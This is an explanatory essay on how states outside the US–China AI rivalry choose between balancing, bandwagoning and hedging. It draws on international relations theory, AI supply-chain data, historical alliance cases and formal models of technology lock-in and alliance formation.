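# Balancing, bandwagoning and hedging by states choosing between rival AI powers

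## What choices do states outside the US–China rivalry have?

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems and hold most of the computing power behind them. Every other state gets much of its AI from one or both, so it must decide how closely to tie itself to each.

International relations scholars describe three main choices. A state can balance against the stronger or more threatening power by opposing it, bandwagon by aligning with it, or hedge by refusing to take sides and insuring itself against both. Scholars developed these ideas mainly for armies, alliances and trade. AI complicates them because different countries lead in different layers of the technology, so a state may depend on the United States for one part of its AI and on China for another.

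### The AI stack

The layers of the AI stack are, from bottom to top, energy, chips, data centres and cloud services, models, and applications. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it.

Energy mainly means electricity for data centres. It is the easiest layer to enter because most states can supply at least some of that electricity from their own territory.

Chips are far harder to obtain independently. The American company Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei, China's main alternative, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But American chip designers cannot do without suppliers in other countries. Europe,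 Japan and South Korea supply the lithography machines that print circuits, along with optics, wafers and the fast memory that AI processors need, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

Data centres house the chips, and cloud companies rent out the computing power over the internet. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. China has three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

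China is much closer to the United States in models, the trained systems themselves. South Korea's science ministry, which Brookings cites, credits the United States with 59 notable models in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with eight. Chinese developers also release many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's continuing permission. Some of these are nearly as capable as frontier models, the most capable at any given time, and cost very little to obtain, so a government has less reason to pay for a general-purpose model of its own.

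Applications put models to work in offices, hospitals and factories, and leadership in this layer depends on use. China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, and Japan has decades of data from its factory floors. AI can also be widely used in a country without a strong position in the lower layers of the technology stack. Stanford HAI estimates that 61% of people in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates use generative AI, compared with 28% in the United States.

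*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, rather than the simplified five layers. It distinguishes positions a country holds through companies headquartered there from those it holds through production on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland occupy nine of the recorded positions, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through production on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Neither kind of presence gives a government control by itself, because a foreign owner can close a plant and a domestic company can depend on factories abroad.

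This is why almost no state can supply the whole stack. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that full self-sufficiency is out of reach even for the United States and China because the supply chains are too entangled. The two leaders still have far more to fall back on than other states do. Japan's Noetra project, for example, has backing from 44 companies and organisations and aims to build Japanese models for robots and industry, but it plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves its chip supply exposed to American law.

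### How large the gap is

Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, and about 83% of it ($285.9 billion) went to the United States, according to Stanford HAI. China received $12.4 billion. The United Kingdom came third with $5.9 billion, while France received $4.4 billion and Japan $1.1 billion. All the states other than the United States and China together received about $46 billion, or 13%.

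The Chinese figure understates national effort because it leaves out state money. Government guidance funds, which invest for both profit and policy, put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Adding that entire sum to China's private investment in 2025 would still leave the total below American private investment that year. But guidance funds are only one channel of state support, so the actual size of the gap remains uncertain.

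Computing power is a better guide because it counts equipment regardless of who paid for it. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving roughly 18% for everyone else. The American share is still growing. It reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news site (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18% of the world total, but many of its chips are weaker models.

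Brookings expects five large American companies to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI, while the European Union hopes to raise about €30 billion in public and private money for up to seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres. Germany, Japan and France once led in high-performance computing, but in May 2025 Epoch AI described their role in AI computing clusters as marginal.

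### Which states are middle powers?

All states other than the United States and China are "weaker states" in this rivalry, from Laos and Malta to India and Germany. Middle powers are weaker states with enough wealth, industry or position to affect the rivalry, such as Japan, South Korea, India, France and the United Kingdom.

Scholars disagree about which states count as AI middle powers. Some writers on AI policy reserve the term for the most advanced economies outside the two leaders. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, object that this leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers. They include any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation developers must take into account. France and Canada are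 hard cases because they host Mistral AI and Cohere, which train and release general-purpose models. Both stay on the list because, on outside estimates, neither company has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the threshold that a Californian law uses for frontier models. One training run above that threshold could take either country off the list without making it a rival to the United States.

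Middle powers can also be defined by their conduct. In *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, the Malaysian scholar Kuik calls any state caught between competing great powers a "middle state". Kuik counts such a state as a middle power only if it can launch its own initiative, get others to build that initiative into regular cooperation, and make the cooperation effective.

The label used for a group of states affects which ones are studied, and therefore how common hedging looks. A list of advanced economies includes many American allies, which start out on Washington's side, so hedging will look like an exception. *The Hedgers* (2026) studies India, Indonesia, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, South Africa and Brazil. Hedging will look like the normal response in this group, which was chosen partly because its members have good opportunities to manoeuvre.

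### Balancing, bandwagoning and hedging

Balancing means opposing a stronger or more threatening power. A state can balance internally, by building up its own strength, or externally, by allying with others. The classic means are weapons and military alliances. To resist a particular power in AI, a state could, for example, fund domestic chips, data centres and models (internal balancing) or pool such efforts with other states (external balancing).

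Bandwagoning means aligning with the stronger or more threatening power. Some states do it to avoid becoming a target, others to share in the winner's profits. A bandwagoning state usually defers to the power politically, supporting its positions and accepting its lead.

These definitions depend on which power counts as stronger or more threatening, which is not always obvious in AI. Much of the literature on Asia treats China as the rising power, so siding with Washington is balancing and siding with Beijing is bandwagoning. But the United States is well ahead in computing power. A state that joins the American side to get the best technology is bandwagoning with the leader, while one that joins because it fears China is balancing. Both might sign identical contracts, so an observer needs evidence about motives as well as purchases.

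Scholars define hedging in conflicting ways, but one version is precise enough to apply case by case. Together with Rozman, Kuik, in *Light or Heavy Hedging*, sets three tests, and a state has to pass all of them:

1. It does not take sides between the competing powers.
2. It adopts opposite measures, which counteract one another.
3. It uses those measures to preserve its gains and to build a fallback position.

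The second test, which people who use the word loosely tend to miss, is that a hedger must combine measures that please a power with measures that annoy it. The hedger tries to profit from a good relationship through steps such as trading with the power, drawing it into shared institutions or deferring to it on selected issues. It also limits the damage if the relationship sours by spreading its trade across more countries, encouraging other powers to stay involved, and building up its defences without naming an enemy. According to Kuik, states hedge when the stakes are high and the outcome is very uncertain, for much the same reason that a farmer sells part of a harvest in advance at a fixed price.

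Like a hedging state, a neutral or non-aligned state declines to take sides, but it does not have to build anything to fall back on. Many Southeast Asian governments practise a more active version of neutrality, which Kuik (2026) calls "neutrality-plus" in *Actively Choosing Not to Choose*. They seek ties with all the powers and adjust them as conditions change. They also take positions on particular issues, such as sovereignty, without joining either camp.

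Hedging also differs from indecision, although the two can look alike from outside. An undecided government has put off a choice, and its policies may contradict each other because its ministries do not coordinate, whereas a hedging government adopts contradictory policies deliberately and accepts their drawbacks. Telling them apart is difficult because hedging governments rarely admit to it. Announcing a hedge against a country signals distrust of it, which raises the risk that the hedge is meant to reduce. Governments prefer words such as "independent", "multi-vector" or "equidistant", so their actions are better evidence of hedging than the words they use.

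Not everyone accepts Kuik's definition. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) describe the meaning of hedging as deeply contested. Some analysts use the term for a position between balancing and bandwagoning, and others for a mixture of economic engagement and security precautions. Lim and Cooper, in *Reassessing hedging*, would exclude any activity that requires no sacrifice from a state and forces no trade-off in its security choices. This limits hedging to behaviour that leaves the great powers unsure how far the state shares their security interests. The choice of definition affects how many states count as hedgers. Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, calls hedging the most common behaviour of states other than the great powers under uncertainty, a claim that is easier to defend under a broad definition. But nearly every country trades with both the United States and China, so if trade with both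 were enough, the term would hardly distinguish one state from another.

### One country, three purchases

Suppose a mid-sized country, Tarvia, buys American chips for a national data centre. Its ministries run a Chinese open-weight model on those chips, and it funds a national model in its own language, trained in the same data centre. Newspapers would probably call this hedging.

Tarvia passes the first test, since it has promised nothing exclusive to either side. It does poorly on the second. The chips and the Chinese model come from rival countries, but they do not offset each other, because the model needs the chips to run. The national model depends on the same hardware. If Washington stopped selling to Tarvia, the existing machines would keep working for some years, but neither model could replace them.

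Tarvia has a partial hedge in models but none in chips. If the Chinese developer stopped publishing new versions, the ministries could keep using the copy they had downloaded while they moved to another model. The national model is also a fallback if it is good enough for the work and staff have practised switching to it. A model that exists mainly for prestige would fail the third test.

Small changes to Tarvia's choices would change how we classify its strategy. If it stored spare processors, rented some capacity from a Chinese cloud company at a higher price, and wrote its software to run on either kind of chip, it would be hedging in the full sense, because it would be paying for protection against the loss of its main supplier. If it instead agreed to remove Chinese models from government in return for a guaranteed supply of American chips, it would be taking sides. This would be bandwagoning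 if Tarvia did it for the chips, and balancing if it did it out of fear of China.

Most of the original purchases may be ordinary commercial decisions. Lim and Cooper wrote about security policy, but their objection to treating activities that require no sacrifice as hedging applies well here. If a ministry picks the cheapest adequate model and could replace it next year, its choice is weak evidence of alignment. Rejecting a cheaper Chinese bid on security grounds, or accepting a contract that forbids the use of the other side's equipment, is stronger evidence. Paying more is not enough by itself, since a buyer may simply want better quality. The useful evidence is what the state gave up for political reasons and what it bound itself not to do later. By that standard, a private firm's subscription to an American chatbot is almost no evidence of its country's alignment. Government membership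 of the US-led supply-chain initiative Pax Silica, or of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is stronger evidence, and how much stronger depends on the obligations that come with it.

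## Do weaker states usually oppose the strongest power or join it?

Realists, who explain world politics mainly through states' pursuit of security and power, disagree about whether weaker states usually oppose the strongest power or join it. In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, Fiammenghi traces the question to a speech by the Athenian orator Demosthenes.

If weaker states usually balance, a large American or Chinese lead in AI would tend to limit itself, because other countries would join together against the leader as it pulled ahead. If they usually bandwagon, the lead would tend to grow, because each success would attract more followers, but a small setback could start a run of defections.

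### Power, threat and profit

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz published the best-known modern version of balance-of-power theory in 1979. He argued that because no authority above states can protect them, each state puts survival first and treats power as a means to it. Joining the stronger side is dangerous because that side may turn on its partners once it has won. Waltz wrote that "secondary states, if they are free to choose, flock to the weaker side," a passage Stephen Walt quotes in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988). Waltz added the condition that the weaker side must be able to gather enough strength to deter an attack. If states respond to total power, and AI adds to it, then a widening American lead should push other states towards China or towards each other.

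Walt agrees that states usually balance, but argues in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that they balance against threats rather than power alone. In his balance-of-threat theory, the danger a state poses depends on its aggregate power (total resources), geographic proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. A distant great power may worry a government less than a moderately strong neighbour with a large army and a claim on its territory.

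The early Cold War is hard to explain by power alone. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, and American air and naval forces were far superior. Western Europe still allied with Washington, although by Waltz's logic it should have leaned towards Moscow. The alliance makes sense if the Soviet army was nearer and Soviet intentions looked worse. Walt makes a similar point about the First World War, in which the coalition against Germany was stronger from the start. Britain, France and Russia began with 27.9% of world industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia left and the United States joined, the coalition's share was 51.7%.

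Walt allows for exceptions. A state is somewhat more likely to bandwagon if it is too weak to affect the outcome, if no credible ally will help it, or if a war is nearly over and the winner is clear.

Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objects that Waltz and Walt both treat alignment as a search for safety. Schweller argues that states balance to avoid losing what they have but usually bandwagon to gain something they want. A state can therefore join a rising power without feeling threatened by anyone. Schweller expresses a state's interest as *x* − *y*, where *x* is how much it would sacrifice to gain more and *y* is how much it would sacrifice to defend what it already has. A state that would sacrifice 2 to gain and 8 to defend scores −6, which makes it a "status quo" state that will balance or hope that others do so for it. A state with the opposite priorities scores +6 and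 is "revisionist". It wants to change the existing order and will look for a strong partner with the same aim. Weak or divided states that would sacrifice little for either score near zero and often go along with whoever is winning.

Other critics focus on domestic politics. Steven David, whose work Schweller summarises, argues that leaders in fragile states want above all to stay in office, so they may align with a hostile foreign power to deal with a more dangerous enemy at home. Schweller replies on Walt's behalf that this still amounts to balancing against the worst threat. Even so, observers should consider domestic threats as well as foreign ones, because a ruler who fears an uprising more than an invasion might choose an AI supplier for its policing tools, whatever the military balance.

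### How the theories fare against history

In the introduction to his 1987 study of Middle East alliances between 1955 and 1979, Walt reports that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning, and that many alliances that looked ideological were responses to a threat. He also reports that neither foreign aid nor political penetration was a powerful cause of alignment by itself. If that holds for AI, a subsidised data centre would do little to win over a government that had other reasons not to align.

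The 1988 article extends the test to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. Iran in 1946 is a demanding case because the country was weak, bordered the Soviet Union and had no firm ally. Soviet troops stayed in the north after British and American troops had left, and rebels governed the northern province of Azerbaijan. The Iranian prime minister, Qavam, rejected a Soviet offer of partial withdrawal, then signed an oil agreement conditional on full withdrawal and approval by parliament, which later rejected it. In August he brought three members of the pro-Soviet Tudeh party into his cabinet. Iranian leaders repeatedly asked the United States what help they could expect and received mostly cautious advice. Qavam removed the Tudeh ministers anyway in October. Only afterwards did Washington announce a sale of military equipment, and the Iranian government then moved to retake Azerbaijan.

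Walt reads this as balancing in conditions that should have favoured bandwagoning. The evidence supports that reading a little less clearly, because the American ambassador privately urged both Qavam and the Shah to act against the Tudeh, and several historians consider his pressure crucial. Iran's conduct before October also resembles hedging as Kuik defines it, because Iran combined concessions with resistance and kept a way out of the concessions.

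The 1930s fit Walt's theory poorly. The review essay *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991) cites the Nazi–Soviet Pact and the Eastern European states that aligned with Germany, but acknowledges that the decade was hardly typical.

Schweller mainly objects to how Walt chose his cases. Every state in the two regions faced a significant external threat throughout the period, and Walt defines bandwagoning as alignment with the source of the threat. The study can therefore only compare resistance with surrender, and its sample includes no states that felt safe and joined the stronger side for gain.

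To show that such states exist, Schweller reviews European wars from 1494 to 1945. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV of France bought off most of the powers that had opposed him. Charles II of England received £225,000 a year and a promise of territory, and several German princes took subsidies. Napoleon enlarged Bavaria and Baden in return for their support. After defeating Russia in 1807, he offered the tsar new territory as well as peace, and the tsar became his ally. Schweller argues that the coalition that finally beat Napoleon would never have formed if he had not attacked his allies and neutral states.

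Two of the later examples come closer to the choices that states face over AI. Turkey wanted to stay neutral in the Second World War, but in February 1945 it joined the winning side and declared war on Germany and Japan, because the Allies had decided to exclude states outside the war from the conference that would organise the United Nations. Schweller also describes "wave of the future" bandwagoning, in which governments copy and join whichever side seems to represent the future. He judges that the Soviet Union won over more states by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, than through military pressure. A spectacular AI result could have a similar effect, even in countries with nothing to fear from the state that achieved it.

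These cases show that bandwagoning for profit happens, but not how often. Schweller picked them to illustrate the argument and did not count how often states turned down similar offers, so the claim that bandwagoning is more common than Walt and Waltz suggest remains a judgement.

Fiammenghi doubts that counting the states on each side would settle the question, because what matters is their combined weight. During the Napoleonic Wars many states sided with France, but Denmark and Saxony had little effect on French security, while Austria, Britain and Russia repeatedly threatened it. By the same reasoning, a decision by twenty small countries to adopt a leader's AI models may matter less than one decision by Japan or South Korea, whose companies provide parts of the chip supply chain that the United States cannot easily replace.

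### Land powers and sea powers

No coalition of great powers formed against the United States after the Cold War, although it was stronger than any rival. Layne describes a "seemingly ironclad rule" that other great powers balance against dominant powers and defeat them. Defenders of American primacy answer that the United States is too strong to oppose, and that other states don't want to oppose it because it is benevolent.

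Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, argue that the rule that states oppose the strongest power is too broad. They compared five centuries of great-power alliances in Europe and in the global maritime system. In Europe, great powers often formed coalitions against a would-be hegemon. In the maritime system, they did so much less often. As power at sea became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller, and great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Even in Europe, Levy and Thompson (2007) report in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, great powers balanced systematically against land powers approaching hegemony, but not against weaker leading land powers.

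Levy and Thompson's explanation is that armies and navies pose different threats. A large army can cross a border, occupy territory and replace a government. A sea power usually has a smaller army and wants access to markets more than land. Other states may resent its terms of trade, but Levy and Thompson argue that they fear invasion much more. The leading sea power may also provide things other countries value, such as secure trade routes. Great powers join it to get help against a threatening land power or to benefit from its economy, and sometimes to share in an expected victory. The last two motives come from Schweller.

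The finding may not apply well to states choosing between AI suppliers, because it describes great powers and most of these states are much weaker. There have also been few leading sea powers to study. Levy and Thompson name the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States today.

Fiammenghi proposes a competing explanation for the lack of opposition, in which a state's security first rises with its power, because it can deter rivals and attract allies. Past a certain threshold its security falls, as allies leave and opponents unite. Past a second threshold it rises again, because no possible coalition could win and the others give in, as the Greek city-states did to Macedonia and Rome. The United States may therefore face little balancing because it seems harmless, or because opposition looks hopeless. States that tolerate a leader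 because it threatens little will start to balance when its conduct changes, even if its lead stays the same, whereas states that hold back because resistance is hopeless will start when the lead shrinks. Formal alliance models are meant to predict when a coalition becomes worthwhile, but they need a measure of power, and nobody has an agreed one for AI.

### What an AI lead does to each part of a threat

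Walt developed the four components for military rivalries. A lead in AI affects each of them differently.

AI adds to a state's aggregate power only as far as the state turns it into economic output, scientific results or military strength. The large American share of the world's computing power overstates American strength if Chinese models are nearly as good and other countries put AI to use faster. A large lead in resources is also not enough to provoke opposition. In 1950, Western Europe was allied with the United States against the Soviet Union, even though the United States had far more resources.

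**Proximity.** Distance matters in Walt's theory because it is harder to send an army across an ocean than across a border. An intruder can enter a computer network from anywhere, so distance offers almost no protection against theft or sabotage by software. But network attacks cannot occupy territory, so governments that fear for theirs still have to worry about troops, ships and missiles, which depend on range and supply even when AI guides them.

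Distance is irrelevant to cyber threats but still matters for territorial ones, and this affects how states rank the United States and China as threats. Vietnam shares a border with China and disputes islands with it, so China is likely to remain its main worry even if American cyber capabilities are better. Brazil is far from China and has no territorial dispute with either power. Both can reach its networks equally well, so Brazil has to judge them by their capabilities and apparent intentions.

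**Offensive capability.** The same AI system can help attackers find software flaws and help defenders repair them. Which side gains more depends partly on how fast the defender can install repairs, so a given capability threatens a country with few security engineers more than one with many. AI capabilities are also hard to observe. Foreign governments can count tanks in satellite photographs, but they may learn what an AI system can do only when its owner announces it or uses it. Some governments will therefore react too late or to abilities that do not exist. Walt observes that states do correct such mistakes, as they did when events removed any doubt about Hitler's aims and ended the slow response to Nazi Germany. With a fast-moving technology, a similar delay could do more harm.

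**Perceived intentions.** The same data centre can train a medical model or a military one, so a state's AI facilities are weak evidence of its plans. Governments have to rely on other evidence, such as how a power treats its neighbours and whether it keeps its agreements, so existing fears and friendships have a large influence. South Korea will probably see an American military AI programme as protection and a Chinese one as a danger, even if the two systems are almost identical. Such views can change, though. If Washington began to press allies on their territory or domestic politics, its lead in AI would make the pressure more alarming.

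### Is an AI leader more like a land power or a sea power?

An AI leader resembles a sea power in several ways. Its companies want customers abroad, and selling them cloud services does not require soldiers. The United States is also the leading sea power. Levy and Thompson note that since the twentieth century, leading sea powers have become leading air and space powers as the means of controlling the world's shared spaces have changed. Computing could be the next step. On this view, foreign governments will complain about prices and dependence but will not form a coalition against the leader.

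The comparison with naval power is weaker in two places. First, a navy mostly stays outside other countries, while AI services run inside ministries, banks and hospitals, where a hostile supplier could do damage without an invasion. Second, AI can also strengthen armies. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) argue in *The Influence of Seapower on Politics* that kinds of military capability are not interchangeable, and that naval power involves its own trade-offs. AI's political effect similarly depends on what it improves, which could be a shipping schedule or an artillery strike.

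Whether weaker states oppose the strongest power or join it also depends on which country is strongest. *By Land or by Sea* (2025) contrasts continental powers, which put resources into armies to guard and extend their borders, with maritime powers, which have an ocean between them and invaders and see money as the source of power. China has a very large army and land borders with 14 countries, although it is also a great trading nation. A Chinese lead in AI would probably alarm China's neighbours more than an American lead of the same size, because it would strengthen a military that could reach them by land. The difference would be much smaller for countries in Latin America or Africa.

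### Who should be balanced today?

The theories conflict because the strongest AI power, the United States, also protects many of the middle powers. It has defence treaties with Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Germany. The table compares each theory's predictions for an American ally near China, such as Japan, and for a distant state that neither power threatens, such as Brazil, if the United States stays ahead.

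| Theory | An American ally near China | A distant, unthreatened state |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power (Waltz) | Moves away from the United States | Moves away from the United States |
| Balance of threat (Walt) | Stays with the United States to balance China | Has little reason to balance either |
| Bandwagoning for profit (Schweller) | Stays if it likes the present order | Joins the side that offers more |
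| Land and sea powers (Levy and Thompson) | Stays with the United States | Joins no coalition against the United States |

Japan remains an American ally, which counts against the simplest reading of Waltz. But Fiammenghi points out that Waltz defended two versions of the theory. In the first, states generally balance against the strongest power. In the second, a balance emerges whatever most states intend, so China's own efforts to catch up could be enough to produce one. Japan's choice is consistent with the second version, but that version is little help in predicting what weaker states will do.

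The other three theories all predict that Japan will stay allied with the United States, so the alliance cannot show which of them is right. Japan probably sides with the United States both because it fears China and because it wants access to the best chips and models.

For such an ally, opposing American dominance in AI could undermine its defence against China. Advocates of American primacy argue that China's neighbours are too weak to balance against China by themselves, according to the Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics*. If they are right, anything that weakens the American commitment is dangerous for Japan and South Korea, and both will accept considerable dependence in AI to preserve it. Advocates of a more restrained American policy expect the pursuit of primacy to overextend the United States and provoke other powers to balance against it, according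 to Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank. An ally that believes them has a reason to build its own capacity before American protection weakens.

A state allied with Washington can still make such preparations. Walt wrote in the 1988 article that balancing "does not require unremitting hostility", and that states do best to align with one side while staying on cordial terms with the other. Japan could rely on American forces and still fund its own AI models or buy from several suppliers. It would be balancing against China in defence while reducing its dependence on the United States in AI, so a single label for its whole foreign policy would not capture both.

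Countries whose fears and interests conflict offer better tests. A state that feels threatened by China but gets a better AI offer from Beijing must put either safety or profit first. So must an American ally far from China, for which a cheaper Chinese system carries little military risk. Governments faced a similar choice over 5G mobile network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, so their decisions are useful evidence about AI.

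## Do AI's increasing returns push weaker states to join a leader?

Returns are increasing if doubling the input more than doubles the result, or if each adopter of a technology makes it more attractive to the next. The argument that AI will force weaker states into one camp or the other depends on AI having increasing returns. If a lead in AI helps the leader extend it, a state that stays out falls further behind every year and eventually has to join whoever is ahead.

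The argument that increasing returns push weaker states to join a leader conflates three kinds of returns that can occur separately. Building AI has increasing returns if a lead in revenue, computing power and research helps the leader extend that lead. Adoption has them if a system becomes more useful as more people use it. Conflict has them if a small advantage in strength produces a large advantage in the outcome. Increasing returns in building and adoption mostly favour joining the leader, but those in conflict can favour joining forces against it, because they also increase what weaker states gain by combining.

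### Building AI

A company with a leading model can sell more services, spend the revenue on chips, and use them to train a better model, which attracts more customers. AI systems also help with research by writing code and running experiments, so the company with the best model may improve its next one fastest.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, describe assets with increasing returns as "cumulative-strategic", meaning that economies of scale and first-mover advantages keep newcomers out. Their example is aircraft engines, where high research costs and a steep learning curve kept Chinese defence firms behind the top producers despite state support. They also ask how far an asset's benefits stay inside one country. Basic medical research, for example, spreads easily to rivals, so it gives the country that pays for it a smaller advantage.

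The largest American companies own a growing share of the world's AI computing power, as we'd expect if a lead in AI made it easier to get further ahead. But this is weak evidence of increasing returns, because it measures what companies put in rather than what they got out. Investors would fund the same growth if they merely expected a lead to pay off.

The United States has received about seven times as much new computing power as China since 2022 but produced only 1.7 times as many notable models in 2025. If returns were strongly increasing, a sevenfold advantage in computing should have produced more than a sevenfold advantage in results. The comparison is rough, since a count of models ignores how good they are, and American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. Chinese developers can also learn from American research and products, so returns might be increasing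 for the industry as a whole while the American lead stays modest. For a weaker state that wants a second supplier, this spread of knowledge is as useful as diminishing returns would be, because it keeps China close to the frontier.

AI-assisted research could reduce how much of a leader's progress leaks to rivals. A company can reserve its best model for its own researchers, and rivals cannot copy that advantage as they can copy a published method. The company's lead would then widen as long as the AI's help outweighed the growing difficulty of each improvement. In that case, a count of the models released in 2025 would understate how far ahead the leader will be in a few years.

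Increasing returns in building AI, even strong ones, give a government reason to act early but don't determine which side it should take. A government that expects the gap to widen might join the leader now, while it still has something to bargain with, or combine with other weaker states while they still have a chance of keeping up.

### Adopting AI

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of increasing returns in adoption. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines two new technologies competing to replace an old one. Half of the adopters naturally prefer one and half prefer the other. They choose one at a time, in an order an observer cannot predict, and each keeps what it chose.

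Suppose that half of all governments lean towards an American AI system and half towards a Chinese one. Each rates its favourite at 10 and the other at 8, and every earlier adopter of a system adds 0.5 to its value. At first, each government picks its favourite, so each new adopter is equally likely to join either system. But once the American system is five adopters ahead, its lead adds 2.5 points, which outweighs the 2-point preference for the Chinese system, and every later government chooses the American one. A system that gets three adopters ahead early on has an 80% chance of being the first to reach a five-adopter lead.

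The winning technology need not be the better one. Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes designed in 1873 to stop typewriters' type bars from jamming. Typists learned it and manufacturers copied it, so it outlasted the problem it had solved. Lock-in also makes it awkward to subsidize a losing technology, because a small subsidy achieves nothing, while a large one can shift the whole market and drive out the former winner.

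With diminishing returns, the same process ends in a shared market, because a technology that gets ahead becomes less attractive. A shared market is also possible if the gains from popularity eventually run out, or if adopters' needs differ enough. Ring and mule cotton-spinning machines coexisted until the 1920s because the mule could handle a wider range of cotton and manufacturers had access to different grades. Countries that need AI in different languages or under different security rules might similarly sustain more than one supplier.

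Arthur's model fits some layers of the AI stack better than others. The case for lock-in is strong for chips, because engineers learn to program one maker's processors and write tools that run only on those. It is weaker for AI models, because a ministry can use two at once and replace either the next year, whereas Arthur's adopters make one choice and keep it. Arthur also assumes that the technologies are open to everyone and that nobody manipulates them, and notes that patents and trade secrets break this assumption. The owners of most leading AI systems can change the price or withdraw the service, so they can speed up lock-in with low introductory prices. But a government that foresees lock-in has a reason to hold back from adopting these systems.

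A state can also adopt a popular technology without joining the state it came from. A country that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, for example, benefits from other users' tools and experience without promising Beijing anything. Increasing returns to adoption lead to political alignment mainly when users need the maker's continuing permission to run the system. Expectations can strengthen the effect. Arthur observes that a belief about which standard will prevail can fulfil itself even if it rests on very little. Schweller's "wave of the future" bandwagoning works in much the same way.

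### Why a contest can unite the weaker side

States might still oppose a leader whose products they like if they fear what it will do with its advantage. In *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, Skaperdas (1998) studied three rivals of fixed strength who compete for one prize, where any two can ally against the third. He found that two will ally if and only if the contest has increasing returns, and that the weaker two tend to ally against the strongest.

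Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, sets out the reasoning in a few lines. Let *f*(*y*) be the fighting power of a side with strength *y*. A player who fights alone wins with probability

*f*(*y*<sub>1</sub>) / [*f*(*y*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*(*y*<sub>2</sub>) + *f*(*y*<sub>3</sub>)].

If players 1 and 2 ally, they must beat player 3 and then compete with each other for the prize. Player 1's chance becomes

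*f*(*y*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub>) / [*f*(*y*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub>) + *f*(*y*<sub>3</sub>)] × *f*(*y*<sub>1</sub>) / [*f*(*y*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*(*y*<sub>2</sub>)].

If fighting power equals strength, the two expressions are identical. The alliance is more likely to win, but the partners have to share the prize, and the two effects cancel. The economist Kai Konrad calls this the paradox of alliance formation. The alliance helps both partners only if *f*(*y*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub>) is greater than *f*(*y*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*(*y*<sub>2</sub>), that is, if combining their strength gives them more fighting power than the total they have separately.

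Which two players ally depends on the form of the contest. If fighting power is strength raised to an exponent greater than one, the two weakest always ally. In another common form, the outcome depends on the difference between the sides' strengths rather than their ratio. A condition Bloch reports for that form implies that the two weakest ally only if each unit of difference affects the outcome enough.

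If a small edge in AI really is decisive, a weaker state has reason to side with the other weaker state against the leader. Joining the leader would help defeat the third state but leave the joiner alone with a much stronger partner, while two weaker states that win together face a more equal contest afterwards. This argument is a formal, conditional version of Waltz's claim that secondary states flock to the weaker side, and it reverses the popular argument that AI's increasing returns push weaker states to join the leader.

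### A worked example

In this illustration, three hypothetical states have strengths of 5, 3 and 2. A side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength squared, and if allies win, they then compete with each other for the prize under the same rule.

Alone, the middle state has a 9/38 chance of winning, or 0.24. If it allies with the leader, the pair has a combined strength of 8 and wins with probability 64/68, but the middle state then has only a 9/34 chance of beating the leader, so its overall chance is 0.25. If it allies with the weakest state, the pair has a combined strength of 5 and an even chance against the leader. The middle state then has a 9/13 chance of beating its partner, so its overall chance is 0.35.

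| Chance of winning the prize | No alliance | Leader and middle ally | Leader and weakest ally | Middle and weakest ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (5) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Middle (3) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Weakest (2) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The leader would most like to ally with the weakest state, but the weakest and middle states each gain more from allying with each other than with the leader, so they form an alliance.

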